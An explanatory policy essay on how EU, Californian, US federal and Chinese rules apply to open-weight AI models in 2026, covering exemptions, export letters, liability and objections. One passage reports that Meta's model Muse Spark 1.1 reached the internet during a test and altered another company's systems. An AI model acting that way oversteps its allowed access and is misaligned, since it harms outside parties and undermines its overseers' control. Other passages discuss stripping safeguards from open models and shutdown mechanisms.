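Laws bind developers, unlike agreements with safety institutes, which they can decline. As of December 2026, the European Union has the most detailed rules on open models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce the risks, but they don't need permission to release them. California mainly requires disclosure. The US federal government has acted against particular models without a general law, and China promotes open models while proposing to control their export.

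### Which European duties open models escape

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) to train it and it can generate text, audio, images or video. Developers of these models have four basic duties, but open-source developers are exempt from two of them.

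| Duty | Ordinary open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give information to businesses that build on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Have a policy for respecting copyright | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Required | Required |
| Notify the Commission about the model | Not required | Required |
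| Test the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks | Not required | Required |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack | Not required | Required |

The European Commission's *Article 53* gives its open-source exemption only if the licence lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which also covers training code and data.

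Some licences that look open don't qualify for the open source exemptions. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* gives two examples: a licence that allows only research or non-commercial use, and one that requires a further licence once a product exceeds a set number of users. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that Kimi K3's licence makes large hosting businesses negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. That licence would probably not qualify either.

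### Why the exemption ends at systemic risk

The two duties that open-source developers are exempt from concern transparency. A developer that publishes its weights and explains how to use them has already revealed part of what the required documents would contain. But publishing a dangerous model doesn't make it any less useful to a bioterrorist, so there is no similar reason to excuse its developer from testing it.

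The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add other models that meet criteria in the Act. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per training token, counting only the parameters that the model uses at each step. A model that uses 100 billion parameters and is trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore falls below the threshold, at about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, while one that uses 400 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens exceeds it, at about 3.6 × 10²⁵.

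Anyone can do this calculation before training begins, which is convenient for developers and regulators, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A model counts the same whether its developer removed all the dangerous biology from its training data or left it in.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that developers of open-source models with systemic risk must notify the Commission and ensure the models are safe and secure. They must address risks including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

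Some of these duties are hard to carry out after an open release. A developer can't report incidents it never hears about, and guarding weights that anyone can download makes little sense.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The basic duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order a company to fix problems, have a model taken off the market and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

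The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after launch. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office.

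In October the Commission was reviewing the replies, some of them from Chinese companies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Stegmüller reports in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents during their cyber tests. At that point the office had announced no breach or penalty.

Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Mistral, which publishes weights, has signed the code and Meta has not. Meta still has to obey the Act.

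The Act's main weakness for open models is timing. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that most duties depend on a developer placing a model on the market, and that the Act excludes research and development before then. The Commission does expect developers to notify it of a model with systemic risk while they are still building it. But if the AI Office finds a serious danger after publication, an order to withdraw the model will have much less effect if the model is open than if it is closed.

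Regulators can test open models without the developer's help. The EU's Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own computers without negotiating special access, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency is also experimenting with several.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban should help against websites and apps that offer such material, including those that use open models. It will be much harder to enforce against someone who runs a model on a laptop at home.

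### California and New York

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026 and covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk. Huxiu notes that the total includes computing used for retraining. These developers must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

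Publishing weights hardly changes these duties. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, so an open release requires a report just as a paid service does. The law neither exempts open models nor holds them to a stricter test. Large developers must also describe how they protect unreleased weights, but this duty ends for a model once its weights are public.

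SB 53 does not count a catastrophic risk that comes from information already available in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer making the marginal-risk argument can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's open model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach and also doesn't treat open weights as a separate class. It requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days. According to Huxiu, an Illinois act goes further by listing development itself as a trigger for regulation.

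California's law could improve release decisions by making developers explain them in public. But it doesn't stop them from publishing a model after alarming test results, as long as they make the required disclosures and don't mislead anyone.

### The federal letter of June 2026

The US government had tried to control model weights before 2026. A January 2025 rule put export controls on the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. In May 2025, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* recounts, the Commerce Department began to rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

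The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June 2026 was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department impose a licence requirement on a company by notifying it privately, without first writing a general rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the department made an exception for certain trusted partners in a second letter on 26 June. Fable came back on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. Dawn reports that OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for its new closed model, GPT-5.6.

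The department's authority to do this was unclear. The Harvard Law Review asked whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software, as an article in Lawfare noted.

Downloading an open model looks much more like an export than using a closed model remotely does, because the user receives the model itself. But American export rules generally don't apply to published software and technology, so the government used export controls on closed models, which their developers can still switch off.

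The day after the June order, the foreign developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model any business could download without worrying about borders, according to another article in Lawfare. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Much of that fall must have come before the order, so cheaper models probably caused more of it than fear of the US government did.

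### From threats to an exemption

Moonshot's Kimi K3 brought Chinese open models into the dispute in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation could account for Kimi K3's performance.

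Bessent also mentioned the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology but would not by itself stop anyone from downloading its models. The White House preferred bans on particular models to a ban on all Chinese open weights, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Sharma wrote in early September that the administration was reportedly considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The July industry letter had opposed broad restrictions.

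In August the US administration introduced a voluntary safety review for advanced models. Few details are public, but the review apparently leaves out all open-weight models, American and Chinese. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes this partly to lobbying led by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association.

MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes no sense, and uses Meta as an example. During a test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the exemption is as broad as it appears, that version could skip the government's review because Meta would no longer be able to withdraw it.

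A supporter of the exemption could answer that there is little point in testing safeguards that people can remove in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them, but this reply is weak because a closed developer can cut off customers who try. A better reply is that the government should test an open model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The review would then help in deciding whether to publish the model at all.

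### What Congress could change

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. It could remove some of the doubt about orders like the June letter, and it might require American hosting companies to get a licence before letting foreign customers run a controlled model. It would not cover people who run their own copies, so it could make downloadable models more attractive abroad.

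According to Soares, some lawmakers have also proposed an AI "kill switch", which would require developers to be able to suspend or shut down their models if a severe risk appeared. A closed developer could comply, but an open developer could not do this for copies it no longer controls. Depending on the wording, such a law would either exempt open weights or effectively ban publishing the models it covered.

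MacCarthy wants Congress to require risk reviews for both open and closed models and to ban those that fail. Such a law could work for open weights if models had to pass the review before release. If the government could act only after release, it would have the same problem as the EU's AI Office.

### China's promotion and control of open models

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI, the Atlantic Council reports. Around the same time, China's commerce ministry was reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about tighter export controls. These controls might limit the transfer of training data and model weights abroad, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

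China followed this in October by formally proposing new export controls. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the power to stop the flow of models, not that it intends to do so now. Uren had expected something like this because he doubted that the Chinese government would long tolerate increasingly dangerous models with removable safeguards.

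China also has technical guidance on open models. TC260, the committee that writes its cybersecurity standards, published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. The framework warns that faults in an open model can spread to everything people build with it, and that criminals can adapt such models more easily. It does not ban open release.

Export controls would matter more than guidance because they could apply before a developer publishes anything. A company can't post weights publicly for Chinese users without also making them available to foreigners, so a strict rule would in effect stop open release. Since most of the leading open-weight models come from China, Chinese export controls could reduce the supply of new ones far more than an American ban could, though people would still have their copies of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2.

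### Where the law can reach published weights

In September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place that many users must pass through and a government can reach. In November, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one.

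| Point of control | What a government can do | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before publication | Require tests, delay the release or forbid it | A developer in another country |
| Platforms that host files | Order them to remove a model | Anyone who already has a copy or finds one elsewhere |
| Cloud companies | Forbid them to run a model, or make them check customers | Anyone with enough computers of their own, or a foreign host |
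| Government purchasing | Keep a model off official systems and out of contracts | Everyone outside government |
| Businesses | Restrict use in particular products or industries | Criminals, and companies abroad |

The United States has mostly used the fourth of these. Sharma writes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models applies through government purchasing. For example, the annual defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. This protects official data but does not stop criminals from using the models.

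Cloud companies are the most promising place to regulate the largest models, because few people own the 64 specialised chips that running one can take. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but agrees that policymakers should look to firms that provide access to models. Regulating cloud companies would do little about a model small enough to run on a laptop.

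MacCarthy compares a ban on dangerous models to gun control, which makes the public safer even though some people evade it. He argues that a ban would drive such models onto the dark web and make them unattractive to ordinary users. This is a fair point about casual misuse, but gun laws work partly because each gun has to be made or smuggled separately, while one leaked copy of a model can supply everyone. MacCarthy accepts that American law has little reach abroad, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow dangers such as biological weapons.

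Businesses are easy to regulate because they can be located, audited and penalized. The National Law Review warns that American companies could break export rules when dealing with Chinese AI models, for instance by sending controlled technical data to a service in China. Running the weights on their own computers avoids that particular problem. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that many regulatory frameworks do not yet distinguish open-weight from closed models, so a hospital or bank usually has the same duties whichever it uses.

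### Who has to pay for harm

Liability can influence developers before a release because they know they may have to pay afterwards. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. People injured by a defective product will be able to claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless.

The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project like OpenCog would normally be exempt, but a business that puts an open model into a paid product can be liable if a fault in the model injures a customer. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service.

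Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market takes on the maker's responsibilities. In the hospital case, this might apply to a company that sold a model with its refusals removed, but probably not to the hobbyist, who gave the model away. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the hospital would need another legal claim to recover its own losses.

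In the United States, most such cases would depend on ordinary negligence law, and a developer could argue that the criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation. *Unbundling AI Openness*, a paper by American academics, considers the liability of developers and distributors separately from that of users, which is sensible because these groups differ so much in their power to prevent harm. An order making American hosts liable for Chinese models would target companies that courts can easily reach, but a host might respond by removing every model that carried any legal risk, including useful ones.

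### Four objections to tighter rules

Restrictions on open models can protect the companies that sell closed ones. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices, and warns that other countries would retaliate. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* also predicts that restrictions would favour large AI companies.

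This argument is strong against banning models because they are Chinese or cheap, but weaker against testing every model above a certain capability level, since closed developers would have to pass the same tests. Testing is still expensive for a small developer, so a fair rule would need public funding or simpler tests for weaker models.

An article in Just Security argues that export controls would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy the core of open access. Universities would need permission to fine-tune or examine a model. But most research doesn't need the most dangerous model available, and a law could restrict only models that fail their tests, while giving approved researchers access to them. That would still exclude some good researchers without an institution behind them.

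**Free expression.** In 2000, a US federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley*, a case about encryption, that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech too. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, which few people could do with a file of weights. But a government that can forbid publication in advance might abuse that power whatever the file contains.

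Vagle recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections, regardless of how courts answer the question. These would probably include precise criteria, a short deadline for the government's decision and a quick appeal to a judge. They would also make it harder to send another secret letter like the one in June.

**National independence.** After the United States cut off Fable and Mythos, President Macron of France warned about depending on a country that can "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch off an open model. Sharma agrees that open models give countries real control, but only over one part of what they need. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia launched in 2025 was a Chinese model running on Chinese chips. A country that uses an open model also depends on the developer for the next version.

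Requiring developers to test models before release wouldn't take away the copies countries already have, so it is easier to reconcile with independence than a ban. CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* supports open models as a route to European independence and says governments must invest in safety at the same time.

All four objections are strongest against blocking a release. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* would allow a block only if product safeguards and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time, and would require extraordinary evidence. That standard is too strict for open weights, because the best evidence of harm may appear only after release. A temporary delay for a specific test should require much less evidence than a permanent ban.

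### Were Goertzel and Pitt right that governments wouldn't ban AGI?

Goertzel and Pitt predicted in 2012 that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI explicitly, either before or after an "AGI Sputnik moment". By this they meant an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI was close.

The prediction has held so far. Neither the EU, the United States nor China has banned AGI research, and the EU's AI Act largely exempts research that comes before a product. Two of their arguments look especially good: early AI would be too valuable to give up, and if one country slowed down, others would speed up to gain an advantage. The American debate about Kimi K3 was largely about this competition.

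They also warned that a failed ban might be worse than none, because development would move to countries that cared less about safety. A mild version of this happened after the June order. There was a rush to promote open models, and some customers started looking for models that the US government couldn't switch off, though this doesn't show that development became less safe.

Goertzel and Pitt's argument about definitions has held up less well. They said that nobody could distinguish AGI from ordinary AI clearly enough to write the difference into law, and researchers still have no agreed test for AGI. Governments avoided this problem by regulating models according to the computing used to train them, or according to particular dangers such as hacking. These measures are crude, but they don't require governments to define AGI.

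Goertzel and Pitt also thought that monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible, since it does not leave a physical trace as a nuclear test does. They were wrong about training the largest models, which requires huge data centres and large numbers of specialised chips, but much closer to the truth about people modifying a published model. They imagined hackers putting illegally smart characters into video games after a government had limited how intelligent AI could be. People running a banned model at home would be just as hard to stop.

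Their worst mistake was underestimating how willing governments would be to interfere with AI that people already found useful. They called the idea of any modern government holding back such technology "remote and absurd", and said it was hard to imagine the United States forcing people to return to a worse search engine. In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter that forced Anthropic's customers to go back to weaker models for almost three weeks.
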